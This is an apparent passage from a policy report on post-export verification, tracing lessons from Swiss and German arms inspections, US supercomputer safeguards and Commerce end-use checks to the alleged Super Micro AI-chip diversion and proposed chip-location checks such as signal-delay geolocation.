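EFK thought the visits were less effective and used more resources than audits of exporting companies at home. It cited Ghana, which re-exported assault rifles and grenade launchers to Spain two years after a Swiss inspection. It also suggested making more use of manufacturers, who usually know where their products are through warranties, maintenance contracts and spare parts. SECO agreed about the manufacturers but defended the visits as one of the most effective tools against unwanted transfers. It replied that the programme took up a single full-time post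 and let officials see up close how a foreign force handles its weapons. SECO had changed its export practice towards individual countries as a result, and said it could hardly have done so without the visits.

Germany decided on similar checks in 2015 and carried out the first in 2017. They apply mainly to small arms and light weapons sold to states outside the EU and NATO, except for a few that Germany treats like NATO members. Before it gets the weapons, the buyer has to agree that inspectors may visit. If inspectors find a breach or the buyer refuses a visit, Germany generally supplies it with no more war weapons or closely related equipment until it fixes the problem.

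All twelve German visits from 2017 to 2023 ended without objections, GKKE reports. Seven more followed in 2024, but it isn't publicly known whether all of those also ended without objections. In 2025 inspectors went to Indonesia, India, Singapore and Brazil, according to the government's annual export report, published by the German parliament. The total is 23 visits in nine years. The government explains the small number partly by its own restraint in exporting small arms. In 2025 small arms and light weapons made up only about €21 million of the €4.6 billion in arms exports it licensed to these states. GKKE wants the checks extended to larger weapons, which could also be transferred illegally.

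German inspectors, like the American ones, check whether the stated recipient still has the weapons. Kriener (2025), in *Das Völkerrecht nach dem Export deutscher Kriegswaffen*, calls for also checking how buyers use the weapons and whether that use complies with international law. Under the EU's revised common rules on arms exports, adopted in April 2025, member states may require end-users to accept verification but are not obliged to.

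Switzerland may now inspect less. On 29 November 2026, 54.3% of voters approved a change to the War Materiel Act, and buyers will no longer need Swiss consent in every case before passing weapons on, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026). The government can still demand a declaration where foreign policy, neutrality or security requires it, but without a declaration it has no right to inspect. The legal scholar Schmid told plädoyer, a Swiss law magazine, that once weapons leave without a declaration, there is no control over their onward transfer. Supporters said the arms industry needed the reform, while critics feared that extremists and lawless states would get Swiss weapons more easily, according to Keaten's *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (2026).

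### Do outsiders catch what inspectors miss?

In Syria, Yemen and Iraq, reporters and field researchers found diversions where no official inspector was looking, so these cases do not show that they find what inspectors overlook. Switzerland had no right to inspect the grenades in 2004. American staff monitored equipment in the Gulf, but the vehicles were in Yemen. European exporters were unlikely to count missiles in American depots.

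Ghana is the closest to a case that inspectors missed, because an inspection had taken place. According to EFK, the Swiss got a useful tip from foreign authorities, not journalists. But the re-export came two years after the visit, so the inspectors may have accurately reported what they saw. An inspection is evidence about one shipment on one day. German inspectors raised no objections after visiting the UAE, for instance, which is compatible with everything CNN found in Yemen.

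The public record also favours outside investigators over inspectors, because journalists publish the diversions they find, while governments may keep inspectors' reports confidential. The Jordanian result became public more than a year later, and only because the Swiss broadcaster SRF used a right of access to official documents. If a buyer quietly retrieves missing rifles before a visit, there may be nothing to publish. Deterred sales are as hard to count here as under the American programmes, although according to the headline of a *Die Welt* article cited by GKKE, the threat of a German check put off an Arab customer. One headline is weak evidence, and SECO's praise for its own visits is not independent.

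There must also be diversions that nobody has found. Reporters and CAR's investigators work in wars they can reach, and they notice weapons that look out of place. They may never learn of a pistol that an army officer sells to a criminal in a peaceful country. A fair comparison would need the results of all the Swiss and German visits and a search for weapons from the same shipments that later turned up elsewhere, but no one has published that.

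Inspectors can discover a shortage while the exporter still has deliveries to withhold, as they did in Lebanon. By the time a reporter photographs a grenade in a war zone, it is usually too late to get the rest back. But inspections can also come too late. The German government says a visit makes sense only after the buyer has had the weapons for some time, and the Bulgarian missile reached Islamic State in less than two months.

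## Supercomputers and other dual-use goods

The owner of a supercomputer, unlike the owner of a hand grenade, can upgrade it or use it for something new. For this reason, the supercomputers that American companies exported in the 1980s and 1990s are the closest historical precedent for AI models with latent capabilities. US officials worried most about nuclear weapons, because designers can use a fast computer to simulate what they would otherwise have to test with an explosion. But according to a list GAO gave the Senate in May 2000, forecasting weather, designing advanced aircraft and modeling the effect of blasts on underground structures all needed about the same computing power.

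Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, traces formal safeguards on supercomputers to 1984, after Japanese companies had also learned to build them. He considers the controls effective until the mid to late 1980s. Supercomputers were then large and rare and needed long-term support from the maker, so they were hard to get or run secretly.

### The Cray at India's weather centre

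In the mid-1980s India wanted a supercomputer from the American company Cray Research to forecast the monsoon. Negotiators were deadlocked for a year before they tentatively agreed on safeguards in December 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. In October 1987 the United States cleared a $20 million sale, but of a single-processor machine instead of the two-processor model India had asked for, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. A minister told the Rajya Sabha (1988), the upper house of India's parliament, that the government signed the contract on 5 May 1988, along with an agreement on system software and hardware maintenance.

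The Cray went to the national weather forecasting centre in New Delhi. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the United States barred its use in space and nuclear research and kept it under direct American security until 1994. According to an Indian account in Geospatial World, a gatekeeper appointed by the United States closely watched who came in and what the machine was processing. India's space agency needed a faster computer for radar images because its own mainframe took 12 to 18 hours to process one scene taken from an aircraft, but the gatekeeper effectively ruled out using the Cray.

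The safeguards also blocked more obviously military work. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) cites a *Times of India* report that aeronautical scientists had tried and failed to get access to the Cray for "urgent calculations" for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray officials pointed to this as evidence that the safeguards worked.

The New Delhi case is fairly good evidence because the monitor there checked use, which American and European inspectors of exported weapons mostly do not attempt. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. There was one machine in one building with one narrow job, and the monitor was there all the time. The scientists had also asked openly. If someone at the centre had hidden a weapons calculation among the forecasts, the monitor would have had a much harder task, and there is no public record of whether anyone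 tried.

The strictness had a drawback. India had also agreed to buy a $10 million Cray for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. US agencies argued for two years about how to safeguard it, and in December 1992 the deal fell through. By then India had spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers. According to Auerbach, the latest Param was 28 times more powerful than the undelivered Cray, and India could use it in its nuclear programme without restriction.

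Gary Milhollin, who directed a think tank that favoured tight controls, said the policy was vindicated because India had to build its own machine, the Param. Johnston reports that others who wanted strict controls made a similar argument, saying the delay had set back covert nuclear weapons work. The Param was not a full substitute for a Cray. In 1996 India's main nuclear research centre was planning to buy a Cray for high-speed jobs because it would have had to modify its own parallel computers to do them. Still, the dispute over how to monitor one supercomputer helped push India towards computers that Americans could not monitor at all.

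### What a safeguard plan required

The Commerce Department later used a standard plan, which about 90% of its supercomputer licences for the more sensitive countries included, according to BIS. The terms appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, and they worked like this:

1. *Signature.* The buyer signed the plan as a condition of getting the licence. It promised to use the computer only for approved activities, and never for work on nuclear explosives, missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, or chemical or biological weapons. If the buyer was a military body or a university, or the machine was especially fast, its government would usually have to certify the plan too.
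2. *Authorised users.* The buyer's security staff approved every user and issued the passwords, which they changed often and at unpredictable times. They had to shut out anyone who broke the licence conditions. Nobody could run programs from another site without Commerce's permission.
3. *Limits and logs.* Software on the computer set limits on usage, detected attempts to break in and recorded who had used the machine. The buyer kept these logs for at least two years.
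4. *Monitoring.* Security staff arranged round-the-clock monitoring. They also inspected programs "as necessary" and removed any that did not conform to the licence.
5. *No unapproved changes.* The buyer could not upgrade the computer, or link it to others to make it faster, without Commerce's approval. It also needed approval to transfer the computer to anyone else, even within the country.
6. *Inspection.* The buyer had to admit US officials at short notice. They could analyse any program that had run on the machine, go through current and archived logs, and check that every user was acceptable.

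On paper, this is a much better check than counting serial numbers. It covers location, user and use, and the fifth item deals directly with latent capability. But the people who approved the users and inspected the programs worked for the buyer. If a government wanted to run weapons calculations on its own machine, its security staff would be unlikely to delete the program. AI providers keep comparable logs, but on computers that they or their cloud suppliers control.

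An outsider therefore had to check how the computers were used, but usually nobody did. GAO testified in 2000 that the US government made only limited efforts to monitor compliance with computer licence conditions and relied largely on the exporters. Commerce officials said monitoring the safeguard plans was ultimately the exporters' responsibility. Under the plan, buyers also had to report security breaches to the exporter's representatives. An exporter knows its machines well and may visit often to service them, but it also has a commercial interest in keeping the customer.

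### A closed site in Israel

In 1995 Cray applied to sell Israel's Ministry of Defense a computer with a speed of 2,625 MTOPS, the unit used in the export rules. The intelligence services would use it to code and decode secret messages at a secret site closed to Americans. Experts from five US agencies voted against the sale that October because nobody could verify how the computer would be used there, according to the Risk Report's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

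The government then changed its policy so that computers slower than 7,000 MTOPS no longer counted as supercomputers and no longer needed a safeguard plan. This removed the requirement that the buyer could not meet, so officials could approve the sale. Nothing about the site had changed, and Americans were no more able to see what the machine was doing than before.

The policy was supported by a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments, which had concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already available worldwide and that governments could not control them. GAO reviewed the study in 1998 and found no empirical evidence or analysis for that conclusion. It also found that countries such as Russia and China could not readily obtain computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

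Israeli buyers also wanted to upgrade machines they already had. The Ministry of Defense asked to raise an older American computer from 1,335 to 2,596 MTOPS and use it at the secret site, and a university computing centre asked to raise its Cray from 5,225 to 10,425 MTOPS. Each upgrade would have roughly doubled the power of a machine that US officials had approved only after a dispute. Because the buyers asked permission, officials could at least decide whether to allow the upgrades.

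When agencies considered the sale of a Cray supercomputer to Israeli universities, they disagreed about whether having many users made misuse less likely. One official who opposed the sale said that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access", according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. The manufacturer, Cray, thought a bomb designer would avoid an open network for fear of exposing data and software. The Energy Department eventually supported the sale but opposed the sale of some smaller machines, on which it thought scientists could work on weapons with less risk of detection. Both sides had a point, since having more users makes each one harder to monitor but also means more people might notice misuse.

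### Sales without a licence

The new rules took effect in January 1996 and left exporters to decide whether many of their buyers were civilian or military. The Commerce Department issued 395 licences for computer exports in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997. As a result, far fewer machines were exported with conditions attached.

In February 1997 Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, boasted that his ministry had obtained several American supercomputers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70. The Americans learned of the sale from this announcement. The seller, Silicon Graphics, had no licence. It said Russian officials had told it the computers were for environmental science, and that it had not known who the customer really was. But the laboratory stated on its own website that it helped design nuclear explosives. According to Johnston, the computers ran at about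 4,500 MTOPS, and GAO reported that the laboratory could reach 9,000 or possibly 14,000 by linking them.

In July 1998 a subsidiary of IBM pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. GAO mentions the plea in connection with 17 computers illegally sent to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

Reports from China in 1997 described a different method. Buyers had obtained American computers of about 1,900 MTOPS, just below the 2,000 threshold, and added circuit boards to raise them well above it. When GAO asked US agencies about violations in 1998, they gave it no evidence that countries of concern had illegally upgraded American machines. This is weak reassurance, because a computer sold below the threshold came without a safeguard plan, so its owner had not signed a promise not to upgrade it. Officials were also in no position to detect upgrades, since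 a Senate subcommittee reported in January 1998 that the United States had not checked a single supercomputer in China, before or after export.

### The order to check every computer

Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, which became law on 18 November 1997. Exporters now had to notify Commerce before sending a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS to any of about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. If any of the reviewing agencies objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Commerce also had to visit every such computer after delivery, whether or not its export had needed a licence.

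The review before export stopped some sales. GAO reported in September 1999 that the agencies had objected to 101 of 938 proposed sales by March of that year. Commerce approved 16 of the resulting licence applications, denied six and returned 79 without action, which also blocked those exports. Nine of the 101 objections concerned buyers that had earlier received such computers without a licence. In some cases, exporters got around the review by withdrawing the application and sending a computer slower than 2,000 MTOPS instead.

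For the visits, Commerce sent pairs of agents on trips of two or three weeks, or asked commercial officers at US embassies to go. Its guidelines told them to find out:

- the serial number and, if possible, whether anyone had upgraded the machine
- where it was now, if the buyer had resold it
- whether its use matched the stated purpose
- who had remote access, and why
- whether the room was secure, and whether the security seemed too strict for a commercial site
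- whether there were signs of military ownership or weapons work

These are sensible questions, and the ones about upgrades and remote access address latent capability directly. In the law's first year, American companies exported 390 computers that Commerce had to check, and it completed checks on 104. China had bought almost half of the computers, and agents rarely got to ask these questions there.

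| Destination | Computers exported | Checks completed | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 14 other countries | 35 | 9 | 26% |

China did not allow visits to the 105 computers that had arrived before its June 1998 arrangement with the United States. Another 82 were ruled out because they had come without the Chinese end-user certificate that the arrangement required. For the remaining computers, a Chinese ministry would carry out the check, Americans could attend only by invitation, and China could refuse any request. China would allow no check more than six months after a computer had arrived, so inspectors would not find processors that a buyer added after that.

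Commerce rated all 104 completed checks favourable, meaning that someone had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the licence or licence exemption. An unfinished check found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user in violation of US rules. Commerce opened an investigation and left this check out of the completed total, which partly explains why every completed check was favourable.

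Commerce complained that the mandate took agents away from investigations, and that growing computer power and falling prices would soon make it impossible to carry out. GAO replied that the department could not name a check it had missed for this reason or show when the work would become impossible. But Commerce was probably right about the trend. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor alone ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so a limit of 2,000 would have covered an ordinary new computer. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that more than 700 checks in China were still outstanding, as GAO reported later that year.

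### Why the visits did not verify use

In May 2000 testimony, GAO said that visits helped detect and deter the physical diversion of computers, but that "as traditionally conducted" they did not verify how the computers were used. Energy Department officials had explained that it is easy to conceal what a computer is doing. An inspector could find out by examining the data inside the machine, but this would be expensive and intrusive, and would require experts.

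The standard safeguard plan gave officials the right to make this deeper inspection, so the main limits were money, skill and willingness to annoy the buyer. A computer sold without a licence usually had no safeguard plan, and the inspector had only the owner's answers to rely on.

GAO went further in December 2000 and called the whole system for controlling computer exports ineffective because of clustering, which means linking ordinary computers together, as India had done for the Param. In a February 2000 analysis, Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found that linking added only 10 to 30% to the cost of the computers and said that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security". Clusters are particularly hard to monitor, because computers that need no licence come without a safeguard plan and are not on any inspector's list.

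According to the Livermore analysis, clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. Without software from a vendor, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. Some problems also could not be split into parts that run at the same time. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster did not match a stand-alone supercomputer. The State Department nevertheless maintained in 2002 that clustering had made these computers impossible to control effectively. The Defense Department analysis suggests that controls could still deny a buyer some abilities, though fewer than the threshold implied.

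Adding processors to a single machine was an easier problem. GAO described a proposal to rate each computer by the highest performance its owner could get from it. Suppose a computer with four processor slots is sold with one processor of 6,100 MTOPS. If the licensing threshold is 20,000 MTOPS, the exporter needs no licence. The buyer can then fill the other three slots with uncontrolled processors and reach about 24,000 MTOPS. Under the proposal, the exporter would have had to apply for a licence before exporting the computer. Critics replied that owners could later install faster processors than anyone had foreseen, and could still build clusters.

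GAO also described an idea for monitoring exported computers remotely, using a device that would report to the United States. Government and industry experts objected that the user would have to cooperate and could tamper with the device, and that honest customers might buy elsewhere to protect their privacy. They also said that even remote monitoring of a computer's operations could not reveal which application it was running.

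The Commerce and Defense departments generally agreed with GAO about clustering but declined to set up the panel of experts it recommended, saying they were already studying such issues. When GAO asked for details of a comprehensive study, they provided none. Meanwhile, the government kept raising the threshold, which reached 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, nearly a thousand times its 1993 level.

### 7,680 licences and 428 checks

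In January 2004 GAO published a study of how Commerce checked all the dual-use items it licensed, from thermal cameras to chemicals. In fiscal years 2000 to 2002 Commerce approved 7,680 licences for exports to 14 countries that the United States suspected of supporting terrorism or spreading weapons of mass destruction, among them China, India and Russia. It attached conditions to 99% of them. A condition might forbid the buyer to connect a computer to a wide-area network, or limit how fine a circuit a factory could make with a chipmaking machine. Agencies with doubts about a sale often agreed to it because of the conditions, so those approvals relied on buyers keeping to them.

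Commerce checked 428 of these licences, or 5.6%, and rated 82% of the checks favourable. In 62 of the favourable cases, more than one in six, no agent had seen the item. Sometimes the reason was innocent, such as when the buyer had used up a chemical. In Russia, agents visited a company that had imported thermal cameras to demonstrate to customers. All but one of the cameras were out in the field, so the agents took the company's word and rated the check favourable. In another 104 of the 428 checks (some of which may be among the 62), agents visited the importer's office instead of the company using the goods.

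Many buyers had never seen the terms they were supposed to keep. GAO visited or spoke to 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia that Commerce had checked, and only five had a copy of their licence conditions. Another 13 said they knew the conditions but had nothing in writing. Nine said the American officials had not asked about the conditions. When GAO asked one Indian company for its conditions, it produced the sales contract. A buyer without a copy of the terms could break them by accident, or break them deliberately and claim not to have known.

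Agents often lacked the training to judge what they saw. GAO surveyed 35 agents, and more than three-quarters of the 26 who replied had no training in fields such as electronics, telecommunications and lasers, which accounted for 89% of the checks. But in February 2003, government engineers spent a day learning about some chipmaking tools, then inspected them in China and established that the company had complied with its conditions. So inspectors can sometimes verify use, when a condition refers to something physical and they know what to look for.

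An unfavourable check had modest consequences. Worldwide, 81 such checks put 53 companies on an unpublished Commerce watch list. These companies received closer scrutiny but could still get licences. Commerce officials said that no closed enforcement case had begun with one of these visits, although their database did not record how cases began.

Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendations but thought GAO had misunderstood the purpose of the visits. Julie Myers, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, wrote that a check is valid "at one point in time" and cannot guarantee compliance for the life of a licence. She said the visits were an effective way to verify delivery to the stated user for the stated use, and also informed later licensing decisions. Commerce had recently refused a licence because a visit showed that the buyer was illegally diverting crime control equipment to China.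 It also had other tools, including prosecutions, officers stationed abroad and information from industry.

This is a reasonable defence of the visits as a check on delivery. It is less convincing for the licence conditions, because GAO found that the visits were Commerce's main way of checking use after export. Commerce's guidance from 2000 had called the visits the first line of defence against illegal transfers after export. Myers conceded that agents should not have rated certain checks favourable, and said that a new procedure would stop them from doing so. Teams would also take the licence conditions with them and get training before each trip. By December 2003, two agents had received this training. Commerce also planned to require exporters to give buyers the conditions in writing. The department still makes such visits, including to buyers of AI chips.

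### The chance of catching a misuser

A simple calculation shows how much protection a 5.6% inspection rate can give. Assume that officials choose licences at random. The chance that they detect at least one case of misuse is:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share checked × chance of recognising misuse)ⁿ

where n is the number of misused licences. Suppose that buyers misuse 10 of the 7,680. If every visit to a misuser exposed the misuse, the chance of catching at least one would be about 44%. But a visit may not expose it, for all the reasons GAO gave. If inspectors recognise misuse 30% of the time, the chance falls to about 15%. The 30% is only an assumption, since no one has measured the real figure.

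That is the chance of catching at least one of the ten. Each misuser's risk of being caught is about 1.7%, which is what matters to a buyer deciding whether to cheat. With the same 30% recognition rate, Commerce would have to check about 22% of licences, four times as many, to have an even chance of catching at least one misuser.

Commerce chose which licences to check by destination, item, stated use and the companies involved, rather than at random, so these figures probably understate what it could achieve. Of its checks, 72% included items that would significantly advance a weapons programme. If this selection made a misused licence four times as likely as the average one to get a visit, the chance of catching at least one of the ten would rise from 15% to about 50%. But the buyers of the most dangerous items aren't necessarily the least honest. China received 2,644 of the licences, more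 than any other country in the study, and limited the number of visits each year.

The calculation also assumes that the misuse has started by the time the inspector arrives. The visit cannot catch a buyer who keeps to the terms until it is over and then upgrades the machine or uses it for something else. Under the terms China set for supercomputers in 1998, such a buyer had to wait at most six months.

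## AI chips and the staged inspection

Developers train and run AI models on specialised processors, the best known of which are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. The United States requires a licence to send advanced chips of this kind to China. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to get such chips into China through Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that one of the men helped fill a warehouse with non-working replicas when Commerce Department officials were due to check on the equipment.

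All three had ties to Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls only Company-1, to order servers in its own name for customers in China. After delivery, a logistics firm allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on.

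The only specific sum that prosecutors describe as diverted is at least $510 million worth of servers, between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often give the amount smuggled as $2.5 billion, but that is about the value of the servers Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025.

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. The defendants also allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers in place of the real ones, including at a warehouse that Super Micro audited in August 2025.

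In December 2025 the Commerce Department arranged a post-shipment verification, and some of the same dummies were allegedly used again. Sun and another broker unpacked them, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and put them back in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed the two men. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the indictment, report that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

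A replica with the right sticker has a fair chance of passing an inspection that relies on serial numbers. Prosecutors call the use of replicas an attempt to pass the inspection, but have not disclosed whether the officials believed what they saw. By the time of the inspection, the servers from the spring had been gone for about seven months.

### The state of the case

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists four counts. Three match the March charges of conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, and the fourth, obstruction of justice, is new. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that neither side has disclosed whether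 Sun will cooperate against the others. The court is due to sentence him in September 2027.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed the company. Constantin (2026) notes in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed, but it doesn't establish what Liaw knew or did.

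Super Micro is not a defendant. In August 2026 it announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, though it had dismissed some staff for breaking company policy. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, notes that an internal investigation in 2024 had reviewed 11 export transactions and also found no sign of anyone at the company evading export controls. The alleged smuggling was going on at the time, judging by the dates in the court records.

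The FBI and the Commerce Department investigated the case together. They have not said what first made them suspicious. It could have been the visit, the company's audits or a tip, so it is not yet clear from this case whether post-shipment checks catch chip smugglers. If the allegations are true, though, a smuggler can prepare for such a check cheaply.

### The bureau that does the checking

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, enforces the rules on AI chips. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, 1,786 after shipment and 54 before licensing. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, or roughly 17 for every check. The report does not give the number of checks that involved AI chips.

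Penalties have risen much faster than any agency could add inspectors. BIS puts civil and criminal penalties at about $324 million in 2025, up from $16 million the year before. A few large cases can change this total substantially, and one settlement with the chip-design software company Cadence accounted for $95 million. The bureau also reports a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff in 2026 but gives no headcount. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think the bureau would still be short of resources, and they describe its technology as outdated.

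In February 2025 GAO found that BIS had no dedicated staff for end-use checks in the regions where firearms were most likely to be diverted. BIS could ask the International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, to do the checks, but that agency's main job is to promote American exports. Its staff might introduce an American gun company to a foreign distributor and later have to investigate that distributor. The two agencies had no guidance on keeping these duties separate. Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendations.

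GAO studied guns, and smugglers may not route chips through the same places where guns are diverted. The conflict of interest also affects only a minority of checks. BIS's own export control officers, who work from embassies and consulates, carried out about 88% of checks in fiscal 2025, leaving about 220 for everyone else.

GAO also observed that BIS may check any party to a sale, including a freight forwarder, and that a favourable result for a forwarder means that it is handling the goods properly, not that they reached the right user. This point applies more directly to chips, because Nvidia's chips often pass through several hands. Some customers buy from Nvidia or a server builder, but others buy from resellers, including many small ones around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are generally not liable for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller means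 to divert the chips. They must not deliberately avoid finding out, and they must ask questions if they see suspicious signs.

Policy changes can also make the rules harder to enforce. President Trump has approved some sales of Nvidia chips to China. In June 2026 a judge in a separate smuggling case in Houston ordered prosecutors to give defence lawyers internal White House papers about that decision. The judge had indicated that a refusal would justify dismissing the case, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026).

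### Ten checks and their ratings

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten checks that they think the United States could have working within about a year. The table gives their effectiveness rating and one weakness for each check.

| Check | Question | Rating | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through export documents | Location | Low | Forged papers |
| Site visits | Location | High | Replicas with copied labels |
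| Fixed video cameras | Location | Medium | A synthetic video feed |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Location | Medium | A staged room or synthetic feed |
| Random return requests | Location | High | Serial numbers moved to other chips |
| Signal delay | Location | High | A compromised reference server |
| Stricter customer checks | User | Medium | Hidden ownership |
| Audits of customer checks | User | Medium | Customers whom the exporter fails to report |
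| Comparing declared use with line of business | Use | Low | A suitable front company |
| Compute audits | Use | Medium | Work split among cloud providers |

All three "high" ratings are for checks on location. Neither check on users rates above medium, and the two checks on use rate medium and low. The pattern is much the same for weapons and supercomputers.

Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgment and did not test the methods. A "high" rating means that state-linked buyers, companies hiding behind shell firms and professional brokers would all find the check difficult to evade. Two of the three checks with this rating, return requests and signal delay, are not yet used for export controls, so nobody has had a reason to try to evade them. The third is the site visit, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly used a hair dryer to prepare for one.

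Avellar and Grunewald conclude from that case that inspectors should compare the credentials of the people they meet with a list submitted in advance, test whether the equipment works, and look for signs that someone has moved the stickers. A stronger test, which a dummy server would fail at once, is to switch on a chip and have it prove its identity with the secret cryptographic key that advanced AI chips carry. The "high" rating seems reasonable for a visit with checks like these, but not for one in which the inspector only reads serial numbers off boxes.

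Even a careful inspector needs to know what should be at a site. BIS has records of what exporters have shipped to a buyer, but its ordinary rules don't require the buyer to keep an inventory of what it still has. An inspector without an inventory can still notice that a building is too small for the number of chips supposedly installed there. This may be why Company-1 needed the false leases that prosecutors allege.

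Inspecting a site by video costs less than sending an auditor there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-evident housings, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing cameras in data centres so that each camera is in view of another. Where that isn't feasible, an employee can carry a camera through the site while an auditor gives directions. AI has made both methods less trustworthy, because software can now generate a convincing fake feed in real time. An auditor can make faking harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code.

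The IAEA's experience also shows the risk of relying on visits to declared sites. Its early inspections concentrated on those sites, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Afterwards, it began to consider much broader information about each country.

With random return requests, the chips go to the inspector. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and tell the owner to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres replace faulty chips anyway. In one American fleet of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs, staff replaced about 0.45% a year, or nine in every 2,000. The chance of catching a large buyer who has diverted some of its chips is roughly:

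Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share diverted)ᵏ

where k is the number of chips requested. If a buyer has diverted 20% of its chips, ten requests have about an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If it has diverted only 2%, the chance falls to 18%, and BIS would need about 114 requests to raise it to 90%. So the method is well suited to a case like Company-1, in which most of the stock has allegedly gone, and much less suited to a data centre that sells a few chips on the side.

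The calculation assumes that a diverted chip can't get back in time, but a flight from southern China to Bangkok or Singapore takes only a few hours. The courier's record of where it collected the package therefore matters, and Avellar and Grunewald recommend that BIS insist on an established shipping company. BIS would also need a central register of each chip's owner, which doesn't exist, and embassy staff who can recognise a swapped serial number.

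To reduce BIS's workload, Avellar and Grunewald would give much of this work to private auditors accredited by BIS. No such accreditation system exists yet. The "friendly" auditor in the indictment shows why it would matter who chooses the auditor. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods depend to some degree on trusting the exporter or the owner of the chips.

### How signal delay limits distance

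The most novel of the ten checks uses the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It works like this:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number over the network and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that particular chip and that nobody prepared it earlier.
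4. The landmark turns the time into a maximum distance.

If t is the total time and v is the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled, then:

Maximum distance = v × t ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows at most 100 km. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 500 km away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

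A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may only mean that the network is congested, the cable takes a roundabout route, or the chip needs time to sign. An owner can therefore always make a chip's location uncertain by delaying its replies. A rule based on signal delay would have to treat repeated slow replies, or silence, as grounds for a visit.

Making a distant chip look close is harder. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use private fibre lines and very fast connections. These would fool a system that estimates distance from the usual speed of internet traffic, which is well below the limit for fibre. A stricter system can assume the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres per second, which no cable can exceed. The 5-millisecond reply then places the chip within 750 km of Singapore, a larger circle that still excludes Hong Kong.

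The circle has to be small near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so under the stricter assumption a landmark there would have to receive a reply within one millisecond to establish that a chip was on the Vietnamese side. The method therefore needs many landmarks close to the data centres. An attacker who took over a landmark could falsify its measurements, and one who extracted a chip's secret key could answer from somewhere else.

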